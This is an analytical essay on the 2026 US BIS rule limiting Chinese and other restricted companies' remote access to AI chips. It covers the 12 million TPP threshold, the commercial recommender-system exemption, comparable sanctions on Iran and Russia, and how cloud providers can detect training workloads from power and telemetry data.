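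Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider running restricted customers' work on separate machines. This would make it easier to count the computing power those customers use, but the provider would lose some of the efficiency of sharing machines, and customers would lose some protection against failures. A small Chinese retailer would then get worse service because of its nationality, even though it rents far too little computing power to be a concern.

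Unrelated providers do not become linked merely because they share a customer. Each may see only its own share of the customer's work, so the limit caps what a company can rent from one provider or linked network, but not its total. Splitting a large training run across unrelated providers would slow it down badly, but inference is much easier to split.

### One company's chips or everyone's

The Shenzhen retailer's eight H100s are under the limit. But suppose the same data center rents an eight-chip server to each of 95 unrelated Chinese companies, all for ordinary business uses that no exemption covers. Together they rent 760 H100s, which is over the limit. Whether anyone needs a license depends on whether BIS applies the limit of 12 million TPP to each restricted-country company or to all of them combined.

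Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that BIS did not clearly resolve this, which seems right. Lawyers have paraphrased the limit both ways. Katten refers to access for "a Restricted Country-headquartered company", while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to access for "entities". These paraphrases are not binding, but they show that specialists did not all read the limit the same way.

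The control's wording slightly favors adding the customers together. The 12 million is an amount that a data center provides to "companies," in the plural, and nothing indicates that each company has its own allowance. BIS knew how to write a limit for each recipient, because it had done so in the Diffusion Rule. Its test for a main remote user also looks at one customer's share.

Some evidence supports the other reading. In one passage of the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the control as covering a significant volume of computing power for "an entity", although it refers to "companies" elsewhere in the document. Suppliers that rely on the exemption for recommender systems must report the restricted company's name and the aggregate TPP provided, which suggests that BIS considers amounts company by company. According to ChinaTalk, BIS also expects only about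 a hundred more license applications a year. That seems low if every large cloud provider with a hundred or so small Chinese customers must apply, though one application might cover many customers.

Counting by company also fits the rule's purpose. A single company with 760 chips could at least choose to train a frontier model, while 95 retailers with eight chips each can't train one because they have different owners and no reason to work on it.

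Under the combined reading, the 95th retailer triggers a license requirement even though it has done nothing wrong. If an AI developer already rents 700 of the data center's H100s, the eighth retailer takes the total over the limit. The provider may find it easier to refuse small Chinese customers than to apply for a license on their behalf. Large providers would reach the limit first, although they are probably better at checking who their customers are. If their sites are linked, 95 retailers anywhere in the world would be enough to trigger the requirement.

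The other reading spares the retailers but leaves a different gap. Twenty unrelated Chinese AI start-ups could each rent 700 H100s from the same data center without a license. Together they would have 14,000 chips, more than 18 times the limit. They couldn't easily train one model together, but each could train a fairly capable model of its own. Some of them might also turn out to share a customer or backer.

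A sensible compromise would be to count each corporate group as one customer, so that a parent company and its subsidiaries share a single limit. This would stop ByteDance from dividing a rental among subsidiaries, without affecting unrelated retailers. Katten already advises providers to track computing power "per customer group". Until BIS adopts something like this, a provider that wants to be sure of complying has to add up computing power across all its restricted customers. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the limit and the way computing power is added up among the main issues to raise.

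BIS requires providers that were already serving restricted companies to get a license by February 17, 2027, if they supply a "significant volume" of computing power, but it did not define the phrase. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that anything over 12 million TPP qualifies, and Jones Day treats the two as the same. That is the most natural reading, but a provider just below the limit would be relying on an inference.

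### The attraction of counting chips

A cloud provider has to know how many chips a customer is renting in order to bill for them. It can therefore apply a limit on computing power before the work starts, without looking at the customer's data or programs. The customer also gains nothing by lying about its plans, because 10,000 H100s are over the limit whatever they are used for.

Most ordinary cloud business is far below the limit. Storage and websites don't count toward it because they use no controlled chips, and if the rule is read as giving each company its own limit, the retailer could rent 94 of its eight-chip servers before anyone needed a license. Large training clusters are so far over the limit that small counting errors make no difference. Even if ByteDance rented only a tenth of the chips it planned to, it would have more than ten times the permitted amount.

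Counting is harder when customers share machines. Suppose a provider runs a chatbot on 10,000 H100s, any of which may answer the retailer's next question. The retailer could be said to have access to all 10,000, or about 158 million TPP, or only to the single server it uses for a fraction of a second. The definition of aggregate TPP, which adds up the chips in a group, works well for a customer renting whole servers but gives little guidance here. Counting only the retailer's average share of the machines would be more sensible and would put it far below the limit, but BIS would have to tell providers to count this way.

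A provider also has to know which customers are from restricted countries before it can add up their chips. If the limit applies to all of these customers combined, even a customer with one chip counts toward it, so the provider has to check the ownership of everyone who rents any controlled hardware, including customers who have nothing to do with China. If each company has its own limit, the provider can save its most careful checks for customers approaching it.

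### Capacity is not work done

TPP measures peak speed, not how long the chips are used. A company that rents 800 H100s for an hour is therefore over the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year is under it, even though the second company can do more than 7,000 times as many operations. The European Union instead counts the total operations in a training run, which is closer to what determines how capable the model is.

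A yearly allowance of chip-hours would fix the most obvious cases. If the benchmark were 758 H100s running all year, the allowance would be about 6.6 million H100-hours. The film studio that needs 2,000 H100s for a weekend would use fewer than 100,000. But ByteDance could use its allowance on a huge cluster for a few days and finish a training run that would take a smaller cluster a year. A limit on capacity would at least make developers wait that year, which is a real handicap in a field where models go out of date within months.

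BIS could have used both, requiring a license for any rental that was very large or that exceeded a yearly total. The 36,000-chip cluster would then need a license immediately, and the studio would not need one. This approach would also require more record-keeping, and providers would not know at the start of a rental whether it would need a license. The present limit is cruder, but a provider can check it on the first day.

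### The limit gets tighter and looser at once

As chips improve, fewer of them fit under the limit. It allows 757 H100s, but only 333 B200s or 222 B300s. By Nvidia's published figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, a single rack of 72 chips will come close to the limit or exceed it, depending on which speed BIS counts. The fewer chips still provide the same total computing power, but the fixed limit becomes a defect if ordinary businesses come to expect more computing power as it gets cheaper, as they have with nearly every previous generation of computers. A limit that is ample for retailers in 2026 could be quite restrictive in 2031.

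But continued improvements in training methods would give BIS a good reason to lower the limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a cluster at the limit could do what takes eight times as much computing power today. Ordinary customers would be asking BIS to raise the limit at the same time. No fixed number of TPP can account for both changes, so BIS would have to review the number regularly and decide which change mattered more.

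### Large harmless customers and small dangerous ones

Suppose a Chinese drug company wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Switzerland for two weeks to study how proteins fold. The rental would exceed the limit, and its size alone wouldn't distinguish the company from an AI developer. The company could apply for a license, which BIS would consider case by case, but ChinaTalk notes that BIS has stated no factors for deciding these cases and has become much slower at processing licenses in recent years. A company with two weeks of work probably can't wait several months.

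The limit also misses dangerous work that uses little computing power. Adjusting an existing model takes far less than training a new one. The retailer's eight H100s, at 40 percent of peak speed, could train an open model with 30 billion weights on another 10 billion tokens in under a week. The customer would use about 1 percent of the limit whether the new text was customer complaints or material for a military intelligence service.

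To catch the intelligence service, BIS would have to lower the limit to eight chips, and then the retailer and thousands of businesses like it would need licenses too. A limit on computing power can help restrict projects that need a great deal of it. For smaller projects, BIS has to rely on controls based on who the customer is and what it is doing, such as the existing controls on military users and weapons work.

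## Drawing the line by purpose

A limit on computing power applies equally to a drug company that rents 1,000 H100s to study proteins and a company that rents them to train a language model. A rule based on purpose could allow the protein research. Governments have written such rules in two forms. Some ban named dangerous purposes, such as building missiles, and allow everything else. Others ban a whole class of services and exempt named harmless purposes.

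A ban on named purposes allows any use the drafters didn't think of, while a general ban with exemptions blocks it. Suppose a Chinese publisher wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to turn scanned newspapers into searchable text. Only the general ban would stop the publisher, because neither rule would list this work. BIS has banned named purposes for decades to control weapons work, but its November 2026 rule sets a general requirement for rentals above 12 million TPP and exempts only one purpose, the "commercial recommender system".

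### Weapons and military intelligence

The older controls are in Part 744 of the EAR. Counsel Stack's *Part 744* lists sections on nuclear uses, rockets and drones, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear propulsion for ships. These controls can apply to ordinary goods. An exporter that could normally ship an office computer without a license needs one if it knows the buyer will use the computer to design a nuclear weapon.

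Section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers military uses and users in China, Russia and several other countries. For China, it applies to goods listed in a supplement to *Part 744*. A "military end use" means building a good into a military item, or using it to support the development, production, operation or upkeep of one. Section 744.22, on military intelligence, has no such list for China and covers anything subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it is for the intelligence or reconnaissance branches of the armed forces.

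BIS applied these ideas to AI on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement, it warned that training AI models for companies from Macau and the D:5 countries could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter might need a license to ship chips to a cloud provider that would train a model for one of these companies. A provider that already had the chips might need one to start using them for such training, and a US person might need one to help with it. In each case, the requirement depended on whether the exporter, provider or US person knew that the model was for one of those two purposes.

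So BIS was already treating a new use of installed chips as a possible "transfer (in-country)" 18 months before the November rule. In 2025, unlike under the November rule, the new use had to be dangerous.

This approach suits ordinary cloud business well. The Shenzhen retailer can rent storage, web servers and AI chips without anyone having to decide whether selling coats is an approved activity. It also catches small dangerous projects that a limit on computing power would miss. If a customer rents eight H100s to train a model that detects submarines in sonar recordings, and the provider knows the customer works for Chinese naval intelligence, the provider may need a license.

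Drawing the line by purpose works much less well for general-purpose models. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a language model in Norway and publishes the weights, and a year later an intelligence unit downloads them. During the training, the Norwegian operator knew of no military use, and perhaps the developer didn't either. The model got its military purpose only after the rental had ended.

In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this by focusing on what models can do. It wrote that large amounts of computing power could train and run models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", and its examples included cyber-espionage and weaponized disinformation. Nearly any good general-purpose model could support some such activity, so if capability is the test, a developer's honest statement that it is building a shopping assistant does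 little to resolve the concern.

### Treating powerful training runs as a purpose

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS took a middle course. It applied export controls to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Under the rule's guidance, if a customer with a parent company outside a group of close US allies rented computing power to train a model that large, the American cloud provider should presume that the customer would send the weights abroad, which required a license.

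The provider would only have had to know roughly how large the training run was and where the customer's parent company was based, not what the model was for. This would not have affected ordinary customers, because at 40 percent of peak speed, the 757 H100s that fit under the November limit would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations.

But the threshold was so high that it would also have missed most AI developers. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of that computing power. The control also excluded models with published weights, and most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. The presumption therefore made sense if the main danger was a secret model as large as the largest American ones. It ended with the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

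### What counts as a commercial recommender system

The November rule exempts AI tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services ...", as Holland & Knight quote it. The tool must make these suggestions to users based on their behavior, their past transactions or the attributes of the items.

Whether a tool is "exclusively designed" for a use depends on why its developer built it. The program that chooses the next video on TikTok should meet this test. A general-purpose language model that a shop uses to rank its coats should fail, because its developer designed it for many other things.

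**"Exclusively used"** concerns how the system is used after it is designed. If a government agency took over a shop's recommender and used it to rank citizens by their likely political views, the system might still meet the design requirement, but it would fail this one. According to WilmerHale, the data center must also provide the computing power only for such a system, so running a genuine recommender doesn't exempt whatever else the customer runs on the same chips.

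**"Rank, filter, or suggest"** covers more than a row of suggested products. A shopping site's search box also ranks products. Tech Policy Press' *What's the difference between search and recommendation* describes search and recommendation as two types of ranking algorithm that differ "in degree, not in kind". Shop search probably qualifies, since it matches a user's words with the attributes of items, and advertising probably does too. Fraud detection probably doesn't, even if a shop runs it on the same customer data, because it flags suspicious payments for the shop instead of suggesting products to users.

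If "commercial" applies to "content" as well as to "products", it could exclude personal videos that people post on social media, which are not obviously commercial. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, because it gives social media companies as an example of who can benefit.

The quoted words don't clearly cover training. Large platforms constantly retrain their recommenders, and a recommender in training isn't yet suggesting anything to users. BIS presumably meant to include retraining, because the exemption would otherwise be of little use to the platforms it was written for. A careful data center operator would still want BIS to confirm this.

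The exemption has no upper limit on computing power, so it helps the largest customers most. The Shenzhen retailer doesn't need it for its coat predictor if each company has its own limit, since eight H100s are far below 12 million TPP. The exemption could help ByteDance a great deal, because ByteDance could use tens of thousands of AI chips to recommend videos.

### The report to BIS and the licenses that remain

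A supplier that relies on the exemption must send BIS a report with the restricted-country company's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the due diligence the supplier performed, according to Legal 500. The supplier doesn't have to wait for BIS's approval. The government would at least learn how much computing power some large Chinese companies rent, which outside researchers have struggled to estimate. How much it would learn about the software depends on how much detail BIS expects under "due diligence".

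The exemption also removes only one of several possible license requirements. ByteDance is the intended user of a large data center in the Brazilian state of Ceará, which the developers present as TikTok's first in Latin America. They plan to install 108 billion reais of equipment by 2035, and the first phase should open in 2027. Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* notes that the November rule requires a license for the chips themselves in five countries, including Brazil, regardless of how they will be used. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former White House official Chris McGuire thinks BIS presumably listed Brazil because of data centers for ByteDance and others. So even if TikTok planned to run only an exempt recommender in Ceará, it could still be unable to get the chips. ByteDance did not answer Veja's questions about what the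 site's computers would do.

BIS's reading of the 2023 control could be another obstacle. BIS says exporters have needed a license since 2023 to supply a data center if a Chinese video company uses more than half of its computing power. The recommender exemption is part of the new section 744.24, and nothing in the law firms' accounts suggests that it also applies to the older control. Exporters could therefore still need a license to supply a data center built mainly for one Chinese platform, the sort of customer most likely to want the exemption.

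It is also unclear whether the exemption covers existing rentals. Katten warn that in one part of the preamble BIS says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license. Morrison Foerster also flag the interaction between this deadline and the exemption. If the passage means what it seems to, a data center that has run a recommender since 2025 would need a license in February 2027, while a new competitor doing the same work would not. BIS has no obvious reason to want that. In the background section of the preamble, BIS follows the 90-day deadline immediately with a statement that the license requirement will not apply to recommender systems, which suggests that the passage Katten cite is a drafting mistake. Katten sensibly advise companies to check with BIS before relying on the exemption.

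### Recommenders built on generative models

BIS excluded systems that create content. According to Legal 500, a system doesn't qualify if it is intended or used to produce "novel" material, such as text, pictures, sound or software, or if it incorporates a model that does so. This prevents a company from classifying its chatbot as a recommender because people sometimes ask it what to buy. But recommendation technology has been moving toward generative models, and three systems that companies described in 2025 show how the wording could become hard to apply.

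The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a video recommendation system built by Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou gives every video a short sequence of code numbers. The model reads the codes of videos a user has watched and produces the code of a video to show next, much as a language model produces the next word. Kuaishou reported that OneRec was handling about a quarter of the recommendation requests in its main app and a lighter version of it. OneRec is a generative model, but it probably qualifies because a code for an existing video isn't "novel" content in any ordinary sense.

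The *RecGPT Technical Report* presents a recommendation system for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The system's language models read a shopper's history, describe the shopper's interests, propose kinds of product and write short explanations of the recommendations. The explanations are new text, so RecGPT seems to fail the purpose test. Removing them wouldn't help much, because the system would still include models that write text for internal use.

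Google's PLUM is the hardest of the three to classify. Its developers started with a Gemini language model, taught it code numbers for YouTube videos, and trained it to recommend videos by producing those codes. Google isn't a restricted-country company, but Kuaishou is, and it has built recommenders on Alibaba's Qwen language models in much the same way. The finished system may produce only video codes. Whether it qualifies depends on whether it counts as a new tool designed only to recommend, or still "incorporates" the original language model.

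On a strict reading, a large platform might have to keep an older recommender abroad to stay exempt, even if the newer one suggested the same videos. On a loose reading, a company could keep a capable language model on thousands of exempt chips if the model's official purpose was to choose videos. BIS could clarify the line by testing whether the deployed system can return only items from an existing catalog. OneRec would pass that test, a PLUM-style system would probably pass, and RecGPT would fail as long as it wrote explanations. But the test would still leave language models on exempt hardware, so BIS would rely heavily on the requirement that customers use the chips for nothing else.

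### A cluster that trains at night

Suppose a Chinese video company rents 5,000 H100s in Norway to recommend videos to Europeans. Traffic falls after midnight, so the company trains a language model on the idle chips for eight hours, then switches them back to recommendations in the morning.

This arrangement doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the data center no longer provides computing power only for a recommender. The 5,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 79 million, more than six times the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that BIS counts such a change of use as a transfer even if the chips never move, so the operator would need a license before the first night of training.

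BIS has good reason to be strict about this, because an exemption based on what a customer does most of the time would allow a large training run at night. At 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster would do about 5.7 × 10²² operations a night, enough to complete a training run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in about two months of nightly use.

A divided cluster is less clear. Suppose the company permanently sets aside 700 of the chips for language models and uses the other 4,300 only for recommendations. The 700 chips total about 11 million TPP, which is under the limit, so the company needs no license if BIS leaves exempt chips out of the total. But if any other use means the customer's computing power is not "only" for a recommender, all 5,000 chips count and the company needs a license. Leaving out the exempt chips seems fairer as long as the two groups stay separate, since the company could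 lawfully have rented the 700 alone. The operator would have to ensure that separation, though, and the customer would have a strong incentive to use the other 4,300 for language models at night.

### Why only recommendation is exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the choice by saying that recommender functions "do not pose the same national security threat", but it doesn't compare them with cloud gaming, film rendering or chatbots when it gives this reason. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), doesn't explain the choice either.

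For chatbots, the reason is probably that BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and anyone who operates a large chatbot is running a model that can answer questions about much more than customer service. BIS could write a narrow exemption for customer-service chatbots, but somebody would have to check that the model refused all other work.

The treatment of cloud gaming and rendering is harder to explain. Rendering game graphics doesn't help anyone build a missile, and gaming cards are generally worse for training large models than the chips big platforms use for recommendations. On hardware alone, the case for exempting gaming is stronger than the case for exempting recommendations. Yet a Chinese company could run a recommender on 36,000 B200s in Norway without a license under section 744.24, while another that streamed games from 4,144 L40 graphics cards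 would need one.

A practical explanation is that gaming companies can use graphics cards that BIS doesn't count, such as the RTX 4090D, and film studios can render on ordinary processors. Large video and shopping platforms need AI chips more. That would be a reasonable argument about cost, but it is not the reason BIS gave.

Recommendation may also be less harmless than BIS suggests. The agency lists weaponized disinformation among its fears, and a social media recommender decides which posts hundreds of millions of people see. Nikkei Asian Review's *China's new AI export curbs threaten TikTok's US sale* reported that in August 2020 China put personalized content recommendation on its export control list as a dual-use technology, meaning one with possible civilian and military uses. But the Trump administration was then trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, so the listing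 may have had more to do with keeping control of a valuable algorithm than with military use.

The larger concern is how much computing power could pass through the exemption. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data center sites in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. BIS is responsible for interpreting and checking the exemption. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading could make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

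That is a fair warning, although 69 percent of revenue doesn't mean that 69 percent of the chips recommend videos. Malaysia is also one of the five countries where shipments of new chips need a license anyway, so the exemption matters most for chips already installed there and for data centers in other countries. An upper limit would make the exemption much less worrying. BIS could let each corporate group use a generous amount of computing power for recommendations after filing a report, and require a license above that. This would also reduce the incentive to send recommendation work abroad to free chips in China for training.

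### Internet services for Iran

Sanctions officials had to separate harmless online services from the rest long before AI chips were an issue. The United States bans nearly all American services to Iran, but the Treasury Department makes exceptions through general licenses, which are standing permissions that anyone who meets the terms can use without applying.

Treasury issued General License D-2 on September 23, 2022, during the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody, when the Iranian government was restricting internet access. It permits services "incident to" communication over the internet and lists many examples, including email, social media, video conferencing, online games, online learning, translation and maps. It also permits cloud services that support these activities. The examples follow the words "such as", so a new kind of messaging service can qualify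 without Treasury adding it to the list.

The license replaced one from 2014 that covered only "personal" communications. Treasury dropped that word because companies had found it hard to tell which communications were personal. In effect, it accepted some business messages so that providers wouldn't have to examine everyone's purpose. BIS took the opposite approach to recommenders by using the word "exclusively," which makes any other use disqualifying.

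D-2 opened only part of the cloud to Iran. It excludes web hosting for Iranian businesses, for example, so an Iranian clothing retailer could hold video calls with its suppliers through an American service but could not use an American host for its web shop. The license also places special restrictions on services for the Iranian government.

In 2024 Treasury wrote the main terms into its permanent regulations, which suggests it was satisfied with the policy. The effect on Iranians is harder to measure, partly because their own government blocks many foreign services. Digital-rights groups complained that American technology companies still denied Iranians services that the license allowed. A company earns little from Iranian customers and can face large penalties if it misjudges an exemption, so even a generous one may go unused.

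### Business software for Russia

In June 2024, Treasury took a narrower approach to Russia. It banned Americans from providing anyone located there with information technology consultancy and design services. It also banned technical support and cloud services for enterprise management software, which includes programs for managing customers, supply chains and projects, and for design and manufacturing software, which includes computer-aided design. The ban took effect on September 12.

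This is a ban on named purposes that are not dangerous in themselves. A tank factory and a tractor factory use the same program to plan production. Treasury was trying to make Russian industry as a whole less efficient during the war in Ukraine, so it did not need to distinguish between them.

The ban did not cover general cloud storage or rented servers unless the service was for the covered software. It also exempted services to Russian subsidiaries that Americans owned or controlled, and services for closing down or selling a business that was not Russian-owned. Separate general licenses allowed internet communication and some transactions involving food and medicine. The ban depended on whether the customer was in Russia, so it generally did not cover a Russian-owned company in Dubai unless that company was passing the service on to someone in Russia. BIS's test for restricted-country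 companies would have covered the Dubai company.

Some companies cut off more customers than the words "enterprise management software" might suggest. Notion, an American service that people use for everything from company projects to personal notes, told users in Russia that it would close their accounts in September 2024 because of the US restrictions. Closing every Russian account may have been easier than deciding which ones were used to manage an enterprise. The wider economic effect of the restrictions is hard to isolate because the European Union had already restricted similar software, Microsoft had begun suspending cloud services for Russian businesses in March 2024, and many other Western suppliers had left in 2022.

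### AI and high-performance computing for Russia

The European Union's 19th package of sanctions against Russia, adopted in October 2025, is much closer in subject to the November rule. It bans EU companies from providing AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government or to organizations established in Russia. AI services include access to models and to platforms for training, fine-tuning and inference. High-performance computing includes computing on graphics chips. The ban also covers quantum computing.

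The ban applies to any amount of computing power, whether or not the provider knows of a military purpose. It covers a Russian clothing shop that wants a European chatbot to answer questions about returns, as well as a missile designer. It applies to the government, companies and other organizations but not to private individuals, so it doesn't stop a Russian from using a chatbot at home. Storage and multiplayer game servers are also outside this ban, though other EU sanctions may cover the customer. National authorities can authorize exceptions for certain purposes, including humanitarian work.

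This is much easier for a provider to apply than BIS's recommender exemption. The provider has to know what it is selling and where its customer is established, but not whether a recommender has started generating text or what else the cluster is used for. The rule also hurts Russian companies whose work is harmless, which the EU was willing to accept for a country at war with its neighbor. The US government would find that harder to accept for China, where many more companies do business with American and European firms.

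There is still little evidence of the EU ban's effect, which may be small. The largest cloud companies and many of the best-known AI developers are American, and several of them had stopped or restricted their Russian business before the ban. Russian companies can also still run Chinese open models on whatever chips they have.

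## What a provider can tell about a customer's work

A rule based on purpose works only if somebody can check the purpose. Suppose the Chinese video company that rents 5,000 H100s in Norway says it uses them only to recommend videos. The operator could check this by reading the company's programs and data, but few customers would accept that. It can also look at things it measures anyway, such as how much electricity the servers use. From these measurements, it can tell quite reliably how much computing a customer does and fairly reliably whether the customer is training a model, but it can tell little about what the model is for.

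### What the provider measures anyway

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers check customers' work on behalf of regulators, and listed what providers can observe without reading customer data. The most reliable information is on the bill, which shows the type and number of chips, how they are connected and how long the customer has them. Customers can hardly falsify these details, because the provider assigns the machines.

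The bill also gives an upper limit on the work done, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. If the Shenzhen retailer rents eight H100s for two weeks (1,209,600 seconds), the most it can do at peak 16-bit speed is

8 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 1,209,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10²¹ operations

That is about a tenth of the 10²³ operations that the European Commission treats as a rough sign of a general-purpose model. From this figure alone, the provider can be confident that the retailer didn't train a large model, but it can't tell whether the retailer adjusted an existing one.

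The provider can also measure the machines' power draw, the traffic between servers, and the traffic to and from the internet. If it runs the software layer underneath the customer's virtual machines, it can see how busy the processors and memory are. Six providers told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that they often collected such data to make their services run better. Some chips can also report the format of the numbers they are multiplying, which helps distinguish AI from most scientific computing, but tracking individual customers that closely would be unusual.

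### Why a large training run stands out

File storage makes heavy use of disks and the outside network, and a multiplayer game server exchanges small messages with players. Neither needs AI chips, so a provider can usually rule out large-scale training from the bill alone.

Among customers that rent AI chips, large training runs differ from other work mainly in their rhythm. In each step of a run, all the chips calculate, then exchange corrections to the model's weights, drawing less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle repeats about once a second and that a meter on the building's power supply can detect it. The chips are also about equally busy day and night, and most of the traffic stays inside the cluster. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), the outward-facing network carries mainly supporting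 traffic, such as incoming training data, saved copies of the model and monitoring.

A small chatbot's power draw, by contrast, rises and falls in no regular pattern. Questions arrive at uneven times, and the server keeps adding them to its current batch and removing finished ones.

Training also includes a step that inference lacks, called the optimizer update. After working out the corrections, each chip rewrites the weights in its memory, and its arithmetic circuits do relatively little during this step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update did the most to make training recognizable in a chip's power draw.

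### Where the difference blurs

Reinforcement learning combines training with inference. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference and can take up most of the chips' time, so a provider may have trouble telling this kind of training from a busy chatbot.

Large-scale inference can also look like training. The biggest models don't fit on one server, so answering a question requires traffic between servers. The Chinese publisher with the scanned newspapers could keep 1,000 chips equally busy day and night, because its workload doesn't depend on when users are awake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being useful for regulation, as developers get more out of finished models by running them longer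 and adapting them.

The provider may correctly conclude from the signals that the video company is training a model, but still not know whether it is the company's recommender or a language model. Whether the rental is exempt under the November 2026 rule depends on which it is.

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself, so a non-AI program with a similar cycle would also trigger it. Weather forecasting is a plausible example, because it alternates between calculating and exchanging results.

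### How well classifiers do

Heim and colleagues (2024) relied partly on a collection of computing jobs from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cluster, described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). Classifiers trained on it could tell different kinds of neural network apart. In 2026, researchers studied how to tell whether a chip is training a model, which matters more to regulators. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used built-in readings from Nvidia's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables, as did Kimpson (2026) in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

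| Experiment | Signal | Data | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud | Processor and memory load, temperature | 3,430 labeled jobs | Tell ten kinds of neural network apart | 95% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | Training or not | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one H200 | 930 five-second recordings | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
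| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole data center | Simulated five-minute recordings | Large training run or inference | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one H200 | 23.4 hours of recordings | Declared work or something else | At least 99.9% of undeclared training flagged, with under 1% false alarms |

Rahman and Tajdari's experiment is the closest to a cloud provider's situation. Their non-AI jobs included rendering, video processing, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, all of which a provider might encounter. Collecting the readings doesn't noticeably slow the customer's work.

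Even at 98.2 percent, most of the customers the classifier flags could be honest if few customers are training models. It wrongly labeled about 3.1 percent of the other runs as training and missed about 1.1 percent of the training runs. Suppose 1,000 customers say they only run finished models, and 10 of them are training. With the same error rates, the provider would flag about 40 customers, and about 30 of those would be telling the truth. That is tolerable if the provider only phones the customers it flags, but if it closes their accounts or reports them to the government, it will mostly be punishing honest customers. Heim and colleagues had already warned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high for this reason, and suggested following up uncertain cases.

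A classifier may also need new data for new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers were consistently more than 90 percent accurate when trained on one data-center chip and tested on another, but those trained on gaming or laptop chips often did worse than a coin toss on data-center chips. The choice of signal matters too. *Minos* (2026) reports that programs with similar performance readings don't necessarily have similar patterns of power use.

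In all these experiments, the researchers ran or simulated the work themselves. Identifying work in a commercial cloud is harder. On a real cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), the counters on the network switches added together the traffic of every job passing through them, so the engineers couldn't tell how much belonged to each job. The counters also recorded only one reading a minute, too few to show bursts lasting less than a second. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that one job used 90 percent of the AI computing power behind the meter. That might be true of a data center built for ByteDance, but not of one with hundreds of customers. Customers can also partly disguise these signals, though this usually makes their work slower or less efficient.

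Kimpson's approach fits a rule based on purpose better than the others. The customer declares its work, the verifier records what that work normally looks like, and software flags anything different. Nobody has to predict what a forbidden program would look like. In Kimpson's test, the software raised one false alarm over 8.8 hours of declared work.

But the recording has to cover everything the customer legitimately does. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. An innocent new project could also cause false alarms until the provider updated the recording. The monitor could also miss a real change. The video company's normal work already includes training, so training a language model on the same chips might not look unusual enough to raise an alarm. None of these experiments tested whether a monitor could tell training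 a recommender from training a language model. The MIT results suggest that it might be possible, at least when the customer isn't trying to hide anything.

### What the provider can't see or may not use

Providers generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except when they need to in order to keep the machines running or obey a legal order. A cloud company that dropped this promise would lose a lot of business, because its customers store trade secrets, medical records and unreleased products with it. Measuring power and traffic is much less intrusive, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. Detailed recordings would therefore need protection too.

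Encryption hides the contents of files and messages, though usually not their size or timing. Some newer chips, including the H100, also have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that hides the customer's code and data even from the company running the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how this technology could also let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest. The video company, for example, might prove that its chips had run only one approved program, but somebody would first have to inspect that program to confirm that it was a recommender. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered these techniques unproven in commercial use.

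Data protection law limits what a provider may do with its information about customers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which Norway also applies, protects people rather than companies. A server's power draw is therefore usually not personal data, but login records and employees' names are. A provider that collected them for billing needs a legal basis for using them to enforce export controls. Sending them to the US government is harder, since the European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country if it is a US ally. That might work for a German customer but wouldn't help with a Chinese one.

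**Bare-metal rental** means the customer gets a whole server and controls all its software. The provider then loses its easiest way to see processor and memory load. It still controls the network and can measure electricity use. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter that took two readings a second was enough to detect a large training run. So the provider may still be able to recognize a big training cluster, but it will have a harder time telling what a customer with only a few servers is doing.

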